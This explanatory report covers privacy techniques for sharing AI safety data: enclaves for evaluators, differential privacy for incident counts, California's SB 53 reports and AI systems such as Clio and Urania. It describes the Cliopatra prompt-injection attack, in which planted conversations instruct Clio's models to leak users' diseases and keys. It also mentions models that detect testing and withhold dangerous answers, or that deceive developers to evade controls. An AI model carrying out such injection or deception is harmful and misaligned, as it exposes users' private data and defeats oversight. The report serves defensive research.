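- Black-box access lets an evaluator send prompts and read the answers.
- Grey-box access adds part of the model's workings, such as the probability it gives to each possible next token, and may let the evaluator train it further.
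- White-box access includes the weights, the architecture and the training data.

The framework then rates each type of access against risks such as model theft, tampering and stolen passwords. It ranks the ability to change a model's internals as the most dangerous. Even black-box access carries some risk, because a thief can train a copy of the model on its answers. The framework recommends enclaves to protect against both theft and accidental leaks.

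The framework gives much less weight to the evaluator's secrets. It recommends logging evaluators' sessions and reviewing the pattern of their queries, which could show the developer what an evaluator wants to hide. Bucknall and colleagues described this conflict a year earlier, and the framework settles it mostly in the developers' favour. Google supported the project, and staff from frontier developers took part in the workshops, which may help explain the emphasis. The ratings rest on expert judgement, and the RUSI team call them indicative.

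### Partial access to a model's internals

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, wants to give evaluators access to more than a model's answers without giving them its weights. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) argued that evaluators need to look inside models to find hidden risks. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe the design that followed in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*. The model runs in an enclave, where the evaluator can use a fixed set of instruments to record its activations (the numbers it produces internally as it works on a prompt) or alter them to see how its answers change. A separate layer of controls monitors and limits what leaves the enclave.

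These instruments could help with models that detect when they are being tested. An evaluator might find signs in a model's activations that it is withholding a dangerous answer, even if the answer it gives looks harmless.

The controls on what leaves matter because internal data can reveal a lot about the weights. Suppose a model has 744 billion parameters stored at one byte each, so its weights fill 744 gigabytes. If the rules let 100 megabytes leave during an evaluation, an evaluator who used the whole allowance to smuggle out weights would get about 0.013% of them. A cap like this makes stealing the whole model impractical, but it cannot protect a small secret such as the number of layers, which would fit in a few bytes.

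Pour Demain tested part of the design on GLM-5.1, a model of about that size, using eight Nvidia H200 GPUs and an inspection tool from the UK's AI Security Institute. The model was far too large for the single GPU used in the Gemini trial. The inspection ran 33% to 38% slower in an enclave, compared with a typical slowdown of 5% to 7% for ordinary use of a model. McCann-Sayles and Verma work at Tinfoil, which sells the enclave service used in the test, but they explain the result in enough detail for others to check it.

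Normally the main processor records the long series of instructions needed to produce a token, and the GPU replays the recording each time. The inspection tool has to interrupt this series to copy out activations, so it turns the recording off. The processor then sends the instructions one by one, and the enclave's encryption slows this traffic. On another model, a run that normally took 0.445 seconds took 1.567 seconds with the inspection tool and 2.168 seconds with both the tool and the enclave. The run with both took nearly five times as long as normal, mostly because of the tool. Engineers could probably recover much of the lost speed by turning off the recording only for the layers the evaluator wants to see.

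*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a design with the same main parts and concludes that enclaves are ready for this kind of work. The standard set of instruments still has to be built and tested, and developers would have to agree to let evaluators use it.

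## What a published total can reveal and how differential privacy limits it

Secure multiparty computation and enclaves can produce the total of 24 incidents while hiding the five counts that make it up. Neither limits what readers can work out from the total once the custodian publishes it, and many leaks can happen without developers colluding.

### How honest totals leak

Any developer can subtract its own count from the published total. E subtracts its 12 incidents from 24 and learns that the other four developers had 12 between them, so none of them had more than E. If the custodian also publishes a subtotal for two developers, each of them learns the other's exact count.

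Changes in membership reveal more. Suppose developer F joins in July, and the custodian revises June's total from 24 to 30 to make the two months comparable. Anyone can now see that F had 6 incidents in June. Without the revision, the jump from June to July would still roughly indicate F's count. A developer's departure can reveal its count in the same way.

Overlapping groups are harder to spot. Suppose the custodian publishes four totals, and everyone knows which developers belong to which group.

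- All five developers had 24 incidents.
- The four based in the United States (A, B, C and D) had 12.
- The three that sell coding agents (B, C and D) had 9.
- The three with government contracts (A, C and E) had 22.

Subtracting the second total from the first gives E's 12, and subtracting the third from the second gives A's 3. Subtracting both from 22 leaves 7 for C. B and D must have had 2 between them, and one more total that includes only one of them would reveal each one's figure.

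The computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved in 2003 that adding a small error to every answer is not enough to protect a database. They imagined a database that holds one secret yes or no for each person, and an attacker who can ask how many people in any chosen group have a yes. If the errors are much smaller than the square root of the number of people in the database, the attacker can reconstruct almost all of it from a manageable number of questions about random groups.

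Suppose a usage log records whether each of 10,000 users ever asked about nerve agents, and the custodian publishes approximate counts of those who did in random groups of users. An attacker looks for a list of 10,000 guesses, one per user, that fits all the published counts. A list with 1,000 wrong guesses would typically miss the true count for a random group by about 16 or more. If the published counts are accurate to within 5, the attacker can soon rule that list out, and eventually every other list that is badly wrong. To prevent this, the custodian has to add larger errors, publish fewer counts, or both.

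### The definition

Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Nissim and Adam Smith proposed differential privacy in 2006 as a way to measure how much a publication gives away. A method M for producing statistics is ε-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets D and D′ and every set of possible results S:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

D and D′ are neighbours if they differ only in the data of one privacy unit, such as one user. Pr means probability, which is needed because M adds random noise. S is a set of possible results, such as "any published figure above 30". e is about 2.718, and epsilon (ε) sets how far the two probabilities may differ. If ε is 0, every result is equally likely with or without the user's data, so the results reveal nothing about the user, but they can't reveal anything about anyone else either. If ε is 1, no result can be more than 2.718 times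 as likely with the user's data as without it, or vice versa.

This limits what an attacker can learn. An attacker who thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular user asked about nerve agents will still be between 27% and 73% sure after seeing the statistics. The limit holds whatever else the attacker knows, including every other user's data, so it covers all the subtractions above.

Differential privacy does not stop people from drawing conclusions about groups. If the totals show that agents with access to email cause most incidents, readers will suspect every developer that sells such agents, even those that contributed no data.

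### How much noise a count needs

The standard way to meet the definition for a count is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off symmetrically on both sides. The probability density of a noise value x is (1/2b) × e^(−|x|/b), where b sets how widely the noise spreads.

Suppose the true count is 100 with one user's data and 99 without it, and the custodian publishes 102. The noise was 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. Dividing e^(−2/b) by e^(−3/b) shows that 102 is e^(1/b) times as likely in the first case. No other published figure gives a larger ratio, because the noise needed in the two cases never differs in size by more than 1. The definition allows a ratio of up to e^ε, so the custodian should set b to 1/ε. If one privacy unit can change the count by as much as Δ, the same reasoning gives b = Δ/ε. The standard deviation, which measures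 the noise's typical size, is b√2.

If the privacy unit is one user and each user adds at most 1 to a count, setting ε = 1 adds noise with a standard deviation of about 1.4. The published count will be within 3 of the true count 95% of the time. If 3,000 users asked about nerve agents, an error of 3 makes no practical difference.

Now suppose the privacy unit is one developer. A developer could have any number of incidents, so the custodian has to choose a cap, say 20, and count any developer with more incidents as having 20. Then b is 20 and the standard deviation is about 28, which is more than the true total of 24. The published figure would be below zero 15% of the time.

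A larger ε reduces the noise, but it also weakens the protection.

| ε | Typical noise to hide one user | Typical noise to hide one developer | How far a 50% suspicion could rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 57 | 62% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 28 | 73% |
| 5 | 0.3 | 5.7 | 99.3% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 2.8 | 99.995% |

No row in the developer column has both a useful total and strong protection. Better-designed noise would not help much, because hiding whether E had 0 incidents or 20 means blurring the total by about 20, and with only five developers that much noise hides the total too. Differential privacy therefore cannot usefully hide one developer among five, although it protects users in large datasets very well.

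*Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in US statistics on jobs and wages. Disneyland Resort employs about 36,000 people in one California county, and enough noise to hide it would make the regional figures meaningless. But just enough noise to hide one employee would leave Disneyland's figures too exact. Similarly, a custodian that added just enough noise to hide each user could publish an almost exact count of dangerous requests for each developer, which would not protect the developers.

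The choice of unit also affects how well each user is protected. Suppose the unit is one chat and ε is 1. A user with 40 chats on the same subject could change the count by 40, so that user's protection is only ε = 40, which is practically none. *Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) describes the usual remedy, which is to cap each user's total contribution at a fixed limit before adding noise.

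### Repeated releases

If a custodian published the same count 100 times with fresh noise each time, anyone could average the results and shrink the typical error from 1.4 to 0.14. Rounding the average would then almost certainly give the true count. Each release would have ε = 1, but together they would have ε = 100, because the ε values of separate releases from the same data add up.

Twelve monthly reports with ε = 1 therefore give a total ε of 12 for a user or developer who appears in all of them. To keep the year's total at 1, the custodian would have to use ε = 1/12 for each report. The typical noise in each report would rise to 17 for hiding a user and 339 for hiding a developer. A count of 3,000 users is still useful with an error of 17, but a total of 24 incidents is useless with an error of 339.

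More efficient accounting reduces the noise. Webb and colleagues use a version of differential privacy that draws noise from a bell curve. Its privacy parameter, μ, grows more slowly with repeated releases, so 12 equal releases multiply it by the square root of 12, about 3.5, rather than by 12. With μ = 1 for the whole year, each monthly figure would need typical noise of about 3.5 to hide a user and 69 to hide a developer, which is still nearly three times the total of 24. The guarantee is also somewhat weaker, because an attacker who accepts a 5% risk of wrongly concluding that a user is in the data would detect up to 26% of the users who are, compared with 14% under ε = 1.

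Custodians usually call the total they allow a privacy budget. Bailie (2026), in *Big Data, Differential Privacy and National Statistical Organisations*, points out that traditional methods check one table or cell at a time, whereas differential privacy covers everything that anyone publishes from a dataset. He calls this both the major advantage and the major challenge of differential privacy. A custodian would have to plan a year of questions in advance. If the budget had run out by the time a new kind of attack appeared in November, the custodian would have to either refuse to count the victims or break its privacy promise.

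### Other ways to report on five developers

The easiest fix is probably to lower the cap. A cap of 5 reduces the typical noise from 28 to 7. But C and E then count as 5 each, so the total falls from 24 to 15 before any noise is added. Most of the missing incidents belong to the developer with the worst record, so the custodian would be hiding what the public most needs to know.

A longer reporting period does not reduce the noise relative to the total if each developer's cap grows in proportion to the period. At the same rate, the five developers would have 288 incidents in a year, but a developer's yearly cap would be 240, so the typical noise would be 339. An annual report is still much better than 12 monthly ones that share the same privacy budget, because it does not have to divide the budget.

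Adding contributors would greatly reduce the error relative to the total, because the noise depends on the cap and not on the number of developers. It stays at 28 while the total grows. If developers averaged 4.8 incidents each, as these five do, about 59 developers would bring the typical error down to 10% of the total. A scheme for all companies that deploy AI agents could reach that number, but one for developers of the most advanced models could not.

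Instead of adding noise, a custodian can publish the total as a range, such as "between 10 and 49". A, C, D and E together had 24 incidents, so they would learn only that B had no more than 25. The range protects B well, but it would also hide a rise from 11 incidents to 45. Ranges can also leak information near their edges. If four developers had 9 incidents between them, they would learn from the same range that the fifth had at least one. Merging rare types of incident into broader categories has similar advantages and drawbacks.

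Yes-or-no findings reveal even less. If the custodian confirms that the five developers had more than 20 incidents, A learns only that the others had at least 18. But the custodian has to refuse to answer the same question about 21, 22 and so on, or the answers will together reveal the exact total. Making a yes-or-no finding differentially private would do more harm than good. With ε = 1, the custodian would have to give the wrong answer 27% of the time, and few people would act on a safety finding that was wrong so often.

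Many statistical offices set a minimum number of contributors for any total they publish. With a minimum of five, as in the Boston wage study, a custodian could publish the overall total of 24 but no breakdown by developer type. The rule would not stop the leak when F joins, because 24 covers five developers and 30 covers six, so both totals meet the minimum. The custodian could reduce that leak by waiting until several developers had joined before publishing a new total.

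Statistical offices that want to publish detailed tables often delete cells that might expose a company, along with enough other cells that nobody can recover the sensitive ones by subtracting from the published totals. Webb and colleagues report that this removes about 60% of the 3.6 million figures in the US jobs and wages tables. The method is meant to stop only an attacker who uses simple algebra and has no outside information, and a rival AI developer is unlikely to be so limited.

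Webb and colleagues' own approach seems more promising for five developers. They argue that everyone already knows which large businesses exist, so a statistical office should hide a business's exact figure rather than its presence. A custodian could apply a simple version of this idea by adding Laplace noise with b = 3, which has a standard deviation of about 4. The public would learn that there had been roughly 24 incidents. Someone who knew the other four counts could not confidently tell whether E had 9 or 12, because any published total would be at most 2.7 times as likely with one count as with the other. But that ratio could be as high as 55 between 0 and 12, so E could not hide that it had a problem. Standard differential privacy would add the same noise with ε of about 6.7, which is a weak guarantee, so the custodian must accept weaker privacy to publish a usable total.

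The remaining option is to accept that developers are identifiable. The custodian would protect users with strong differential privacy, publish exact incident counts, and protect developers with contracts or a safe harbour instead of mathematical guarantees. This is probably the most honest choice for the most advanced developers, but some developers would refuse to take part in a voluntary scheme on these terms.

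### California's aggregate reports

California will soon face this problem. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From 1 January 2027, the office must produce a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the incidents it has reviewed, according to the text on the legal website Counsel Stack. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, gives the same date for the first report.

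The section that requires the report does not define "anonymized" or "aggregated", set a minimum group size or mention adding noise. It does bar the office from including anything that would compromise trade secrets, a developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The office is a custodian in the traditional sense because it reads the raw incident reports, which give the date of the incident, a short description, the reasons it qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. These raw reports are exempt from public records requests, but the office or the attorney general may send them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

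The duty to report falls on any "frontier developer", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) defines as someone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reported that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded the computing threshold, including some from OpenAI and xAI, though they expected other major developers to cross it soon. More developers have probably crossed it since, but few companies can afford that much computing. In November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) still described which companies such policies should cover as one of the choices California faced.

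There will also be very few incidents. Three of the law's four types of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The fourth requires a model to deceive its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. The state decided that even the Hugging Face breach did not qualify (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

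A count of 0, 1 or 2 is about the worst case for differential privacy. Suppose the office assumed that no developer would have more than one such incident a year, added noise with ε = 1 and rounded the result. There would be a 30% chance of reporting at least one incident in a year with none, and the same chance of reporting none in a year with one. A government could not responsibly publish such unreliable figures about events that may have killed people.

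Leaving out the developer's name would not do much to conceal its identity either. CalMatters (2025) expected the anonymised report not to identify the AI models involved, but journalists usually would. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described OpenAI's part in the Hugging Face breach a month after it happened. If the official report described one deadly loss of control in the spring, readers could identify the developer by searching the news.

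Readers could also learn more by combining a published total with other publications. The same law requires the attorney general to publish "anonymized and aggregated" information about whistleblowers' reports each year, and some of those reports may concern the same events. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on incident reporting for advanced AI, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If all three states published totals under slightly different rules on who must report, readers could subtract one total from another. Webb and colleagues describe this risk in the jobs and wages data, where 54 federal, state and territorial bodies can each publish their own figures.

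Moses (2026) reports in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that Governor Newsom ordered California agencies in September 2026 to recommend ways to expand incident reporting. A lower threshold would bring in more incident reports and make the totals more useful, but the number of developers would stay small. The office would do best to publish the exact count and a broad description of each type of incident, protect the details of users and victims, and avoid suggesting that nobody can identify the developers.

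### Who sets epsilon

The definition of differential privacy does not set a value for ε, so someone has to choose one. The fiercest argument over that choice was about the 2020 US census, the first for which the Census Bureau used differential privacy.

The Bureau made the change because of an experiment on its own 2010 tables. Its staff used the published figures to reconstruct a record for every person in the country. About 46% of these matched the confidential records exactly on location, sex, age, race and ethnicity. By linking the reconstructed records to commercial data, they correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The historian Steven Ruggles and his colleague David Van Riper argued that the experiment exaggerated the danger, because random guessing would produce many of the same matches.

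The new method left state population totals exact, because they determine how many seats each state has in Congress, and added noise to figures for smaller areas. Researchers and local officials objected. Christopher Kenny and colleagues found in 2021 that the noise in trial data made it harder to draw voting districts with equal populations and distorted the counts for racially mixed areas. *Preserving Target Distributions With Differentially Private Count Mechanisms* (2026) cites health research on how the method affects disease maps of small areas and measured differences between groups. Alabama sued to stop the Bureau from using the method, but a panel of federal judges declined to block it in June 2021.

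A committee of senior Bureau officials chose ε. After complaints about accuracy, it raised ε for the redistricting data from 12.2 in the April 2021 trial to 19.61 in the final version. Under the formula above, an ε of 19.61 would let an attacker's odds shift by a factor of about 330 million. The Bureau used a slightly different definition and spread its privacy budget over many tables, so most people have much better protection than this worst case suggests. Still, the formal guarantee is too weak to mean much, and critics could fairly complain that the Bureau had given up accuracy without offering strong privacy.

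Gary Howarth, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, says there is "no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness". Developers and their users lose privacy if ε is too large, and the public gets a less useful total if ε is too small. A custodian that depended on developers for money or data would be tempted to add too much noise, which would make a bad year harder to see. It would be safer for developers, users' representatives and the public's representatives to agree on ε before anyone has seen the data, and for the custodian then to publish the chosen value.

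### Judging a claimed guarantee

*Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is NIST's advice for people who have to assess claims of differential privacy. It arranges the factors to consider in a pyramid, and Nextgov's *NIST issues guidance on a mathematical approach to data privacy* (2023) describes the three levels in the draft. The top level is ε, but even a small ε gives little protection if the levels below it are weak. The middle level covers the algorithms and whether the software implements them correctly. The bottom level covers how the raw data are exposed, including who collects them, who has access and whom everyone has to trust.

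Suppose a custodian announces that its monthly reports on usage logs are "differentially private with ε = 1". If the privacy unit is one chat, a user with 10 chats a month has a total ε of 10 for each report and 120 for the year. If the unit is one user over the whole year, the user's total ε for the year is 1. The same announcement could therefore describe almost no protection or very strong protection. *DPolicy* (2025) warns that narrow units allow attractive values of ε and can create a false sense of privacy.

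A custodian could prevent this confusion by publishing the details in a standard form. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (2025) sets out a card that lists the privacy unit, the values of ε and similar parameters, the trust assumptions, any figures left unprotected, and whether there will be one release or many. A card for the census, for example, would list the state totals as unprotected. For AI incidents, the card should also give the cap on each contribution, since a low cap can remove real incidents from the total.

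Even a correct card describes only what the custodian publishes. A slide presentation on the draft from NIST warns that differential privacy doesn't necessarily protect stored data if someone hacks the server. A custodian that collected all 24 incident reports and published a total with correctly added noise would still have the 24 reports on its disks.

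## Using AI models to read sensitive text in place of people

Secret sharing and differential privacy work on numbers, but most AI safety data are text. An incident report explains what an agent did and what may have caused it, and a usage log can contain millions of conversations. Before a custodian can count the incidents involving stolen credentials, someone has to read each report and decide whether it belongs in the count. The five developers would probably apply five different definitions if they did the reading, but having the custodian's staff do it would expose the raw data to them. A language model could read the text instead and pass on only a category, a count or a short summary.

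### How Clio works

The best-known system of this kind is Clio, which Anthropic built to learn how people use its Claude models without employees reading the conversations. The system is now called Anthropic Insights, according to an update to the original announcement, Anthropic's *Clio* (2024). Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe how it works in *Clio* (2024).

1. Extraction. A model reads each conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out names and other private details.
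2. Clustering. Software converts each answer into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then groups answers whose numbers are similar. It discards any group that contains too few conversations or too few accounts.
3. Summary. A model reads a sample of the answers in each group and writes a title and a short description, again under instructions to omit private information.
4. Automated check. A model rates each description for privacy on a scale of 1 to 5, and the system removes those that score 1 or 2.

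Analysts see only the surviving titles, descriptions and counts, which Clio arranges into a hierarchy. A run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49. On 19,476 synthetic conversations whose topics the team already knew, Clio sorted 94% into the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy test on 5,000 real conversations, the team found no private information in the final output.

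Clio can also find problems that nobody thought to ask about, which is hard to do with remote queries. It once grouped conversations from many accounts that were all asking for search-engine keywords on the same subject. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the pattern revealed a network of automated accounts producing spam, and Anthropic banned the accounts.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, because it reports only patterns that many conversations share. If a custodian ran Clio on 24 incident reports, the minimum group size would exclude nearly all of them. The privacy claims cover only Clio's use for research. When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum group size and the automated check, and a few authorised employees can trace results to individual accounts.

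Because differential privacy is hard to apply to free-text descriptions, Anthropic instead used several imperfect layers of protection, expecting one layer to catch what another missed. This works well against accidents, but an attacker can design text that gets through every layer.

### The Cliopatra attack

Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz built such an attack in *Cliopatra* (2026). The attacker knows a few facts about a target, such as age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn which disease the target mentioned to a chatbot. The attacker opens accounts and plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio groups them together. The planted text also contains instructions for the models inside Clio to keep medical details in their summaries, a technique called prompt injection.

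The minimum group size offers little protection against an attacker who can add conversations to the data. If the minimum is 50 and the attacker has written 49 of the conversations in a group, the system publishes the group's description only if the target's conversation joins it, so the published description reveals what the target said.

The researchers attacked their own copy of Clio, not Anthropic's live system. They mixed synthetic medical chats with 1,000 real conversations from a public dataset called WildChat, and attacked 100 of the synthetic chats in turn. A model that guessed the disease from age, gender and one symptom was right 22% of the time. When the researchers built Clio with Qwen models, the attack named a disease for 65% of the targets and was right in 98.4% of those cases. With Claude models, which Anthropic uses, it named a disease for only 17% of the targets but was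 always right.

The attack succeeds less often as the dataset grows. In tests where the attacker knew five symptoms, the share of diseases extracted from the Claude version fell from 26% with 1,000 conversations to 8% with 10,000 and 2% with 100,000. Every disease extracted was still correct, so an attacker could rely on any answer the attack produced.

When the researchers ran Clio's automated check on 163 descriptions from which their attack had correctly extracted a disease, it flagged none of them. It gave more than half of them the top privacy rating, often because they contained no names. The checking model is given only the description, which could apply to thousands of people, but the attacker already knows whom it describes.

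Medical histories are very different from AI incident reports, but the researchers also extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 chats about coding. The attack was easier on those chats because they included a request for the assistant to reproduce the key exactly. But incident records may well contain keys and passwords, and SAFE, the draft exchange for incident reports, would have members preserve credentials as evidence.

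Kairouz works at Google and helped design Urania, a rival to Clio, so he has an interest in the result. But the paper describes the tests in enough detail for others to repeat them, and the researchers reported the weakness to Anthropic. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk, commented on the attack's feasibility, and said it was exploring better filtering of sensitive details and tighter limits on who can use Clio. Annamalai and colleagues doubt that filtering will be enough, since an attacker can disguise the leaked information.

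In *Research highlight*, the privacy researcher Damien Desfontaines argues that people should judge privacy claims as strictly as new encryption schemes, which nobody takes seriously unless they precisely describe the attacker. He concedes that Clio may not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic was not sharing the data publicly. That reason weakened in August 2026, when Anthropic published Clio's output from three outside studies.

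### The August 2026 pilot and its audit

Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with research groups at Stanford and Oxford and with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations per group. The Stanford group found that in more than half of its sample, people gave Claude tasks that affected others or were hard to undo. Anthropic could review the work only for privacy, accuracy, confidential company information and material that might help people break its rules, and could not veto a finding for being unflattering.

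The pilot worked much like a remote query, with a model reading the text. Anthropic's staff read every description before release and altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of them in each study. This gave users some extra protection, but it also let the developer see the results first.

Anthropic also commissioned a privacy audit from a team at Imperial College London (Anthropic, *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”*, 2026). The team had two weeks and $1,000 of Claude credits to try to identify users from the descriptions that Anthropic was about to publish. It identified nobody, but it linked one group of conversations to a popular open-source project because the group's description repeated distinctive phrases from the software. Anthropic did not count this as a privacy violation, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

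The dispute is over planted conversations, an attack that Anthropic considered in its list of threats and judged possible but far too difficult to be worth the reward. It reasoned that attackers would not know the dates of the sample in advance, and that their conversations would have to survive random sampling, land in the right group and pass both automated and human review. Annamalai and colleagues reply that outside researchers, or people they know, could learn about a study beforehand and would have a motive to attack it. They also cite an Anthropic report as evidence that malicious actors already send Claude huge numbers of conversations.

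Anthropic has a good point about sampling. If it analyses one conversation in every 1,000, an attacker would have to plant about 49,000 conversations to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own conversation would still have only a 0.1% chance of being included. But the audit didn't test this, because the Imperial team received finished descriptions and could not plant any conversations. Annamalai and colleagues are right that an audit is more informative when it assumes a stronger attacker than anyone expects.

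A custodian would be more exposed than Anthropic. It would probably analyse every incident report it received, so sampling would not protect anyone. Developers would be best placed to plant reports, and they have a commercial interest in one another's secrets.

### Urania

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google system that does a similar job to Clio but uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can change the result.

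1. Software converts each conversation into numbers and uses a differentially private method to choose the centres of the groups. It then assigns each conversation to the nearest centre.
2. It adds noise to the size of each group and drops those that appear too small.
3. A model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list for each of a sample of conversations in the group.
4. The software counts the keywords, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common ones.
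5. A model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

The model in step 5 is given no conversations, so planted instructions cannot make it repeat one. If step 4 uses ε = 1, the typical noise in each keyword count is about 7, because one conversation can affect five counts. That noise hides the name of a disease that one person mentions, but a word that appears in 100 conversations still stands out.

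The drawback is a loss of detail. Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many topics it found out of those found by a simplified copy of Clio. Each total below is the sum of the ε values for all the stages.

| Total ε | Topics that Urania also found |
|---|---|
| No privacy protection | 91% |
| 17 | 72% |
| 14 | 46% |
| 8 | 27% |
| 5 | 8% |

Even at ε = 5, a fairly weak privacy guarantee, Urania missed more than nine in ten topics. The researchers could not tell which topics it missed. If they were mostly the rarer ones, as seems likely, a custodian would miss the unusual failures it most wanted to find.

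A language model acting as judge preferred Urania's descriptions to those of the simplified Clio 62% to 70% of the time. This is weak evidence of quality, because both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5 when a model scored the descriptions separately. Urania's privacy guarantee also applies to each conversation rather than each user, so frequent users get much less protection.

Google's *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (Knop and Liu, 2025) reports a test in which an attacker tried to tell whether a particular conversation was in the data. The attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect. Neither score is high, but the attacker did not plant any text in the data.

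Annamalai and colleagues ran Cliopatra, a harder test, against Urania with ε = 25, and the attack's accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 51%, depending on the models. Noise sometimes put the wrong disease in the description, so the attacker could no longer trust it. An ε of 25 gives almost no formal protection, since it lets an attacker's odds shift by a factor of about 72 billion, but in practice it protected people far better than Clio's automated check. The protection depends on ε. At ε = 50 the attack was right 58% to 100% of the time, so Knop and Liu go too far when they write that the guarantee makes such leaks "impossible".

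Google has since used Urania on real conversations. *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026) applies it to requests to create or edit pictures with Nano Banana, Google's image tool. Researchers are also developing alternatives, and *SHIP* (2026) compares five methods that offer strict differential privacy.

### Google's key service

Urania limits what the published descriptions reveal, but whoever runs it could still read the conversations. In October 2025 Google described a system that also addresses this problem, by running the model inside a secure enclave. Google already uses it in Recorder, a transcription app on its Pixel phones, to learn what people record, such as business meetings or notes to themselves, without reading the transcripts. Only users who have agreed to help improve the app contribute data.

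The central part is a key service, a program that controls which other programs may decrypt the data. Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues (2025) explain how it works in *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use*.

1. The key service runs in an enclave and creates an encryption key. Google publishes the service's code and records its hash in a public log that nobody can quietly alter.
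2. Before uploading anything, the phone checks that the key came from an enclave running the software in the log. It also checks that the log contains the access policy, a list of the programs that may process the data and the privacy settings they must use.
3. The phone encrypts the transcript, attaches the access policy and uploads both. Google's ordinary servers store the transcript but cannot read it.
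4. Later, a processing program in another enclave asks for the decryption key. The key service checks the program's attestation and hands over the key only if the access policy lists that program.
5. A small language model, Gemma 3 4B, reads one transcript at a time and assigns it to a category. The program resets the model after each transcript so that nothing carries over to the next.
6. Another approved program adds up the categories and adds noise to the counts. Anything that passes between programs stays encrypted.
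7. Before the key service releases the key to the final counts, it records that the system has used these transcripts. This stops Google from running the same data again and again to average out the noise.
8. When a key expires, the service erases it, which makes any remaining copies of the transcripts unreadable.

Google can't cheat by restarting the key service to wipe its record of past use, because that would also destroy the keys. The phone only has to check the key service, which then checks all the other programs on the phone's behalf, so Google can start an analysis days after the upload.

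Tandon's *Towards Provably Private Insights into GenAI Use* gives the example of a voice note about an insurance claim, full of names, phone numbers and addresses. The model reduces the note to one word, "reminder", and only the noisy count of reminders leaves the enclave. The system does not release a category, such as encounters with aliens, if hardly anyone has recorded a note about it.

*Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) points out that the protection does not depend on what the analyst asks. Even if an analyst told the model to look for a particular person, noise would hide whether it had found them. For the same reason, planted transcripts should not help an attacker much. This is a big advantage over Clio, whose privacy depends on its models following their instructions.

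Cheu and colleagues admit several weaknesses. An operator may learn something from the length of the encrypted data, the programs' running time or the parts of memory they use. Outsiders cannot verify that keys expire on time, because the enclave has no trusted clock. The design also assumes that the chip maker and Google do not collude. Lagzdin and Ramage mention "known weaknesses" in current enclaves, and these matter here because Google houses the machines and could carry out the physical attacks that researchers published in autumn 2025.

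The two accounts also differ on what the noise protects. Lagzdin and Ramage say that it hides each user, with ε = 1, but the technical paper gives the privacy unit as one upload. These guarantees are the same only if each phone uploads once. Google plans to let analysts choose other units, such as a user's data over a week.

The access policy fixes the privacy settings but not the question the model answers, because the privacy guarantee holds whatever the question is. Outsiders can therefore verify that the counts are private but not that they measure what Google says they measure. A developer could ask a narrow question about dangerous requests, get a low count and report it as the answer to a broader one. A custodian using this design would need to add the exact question and model to the policy.

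The system is also limited in scale. Tandon reports that it runs only on ordinary processors and handles up to about 100,000 inputs at a time. Google wants to move it to faster chips so it can run models with more than 20 billion parameters.

### Asking about a single document

Clio, Urania and Google's key service all look for patterns in large collections. None of them would help a custodian answer a question about one incident report, because enough noise to hide a single report would also hide the answer.

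*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference for Problems Currently Infeasible* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues, 2025) proposes another approach, the "trusted capable model environment", in which a language model acts as the trusted third party. In the classic example, two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their wealth. They agree on a model, a question, what they may enter and which answers the model may give. Each enters a figure, and the model can reply only "first" or "second".

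Cryptography already solves this puzzle better than a model does, but a model can also answer questions nobody could write as a formula, such as whether two reports describe the same kind of mistake. Shumailov and colleagues set three conditions. The model must keep no memory of what it reads, information must enter and leave only by agreed routes that the participants can check, and the model must be capable of the task and trustworthy. They concede that people can only partly meet these conditions today, and that the guarantees are weaker than cryptography's. Ordinary language is too imprecise for anyone to prove that a model has answered a question correctly.

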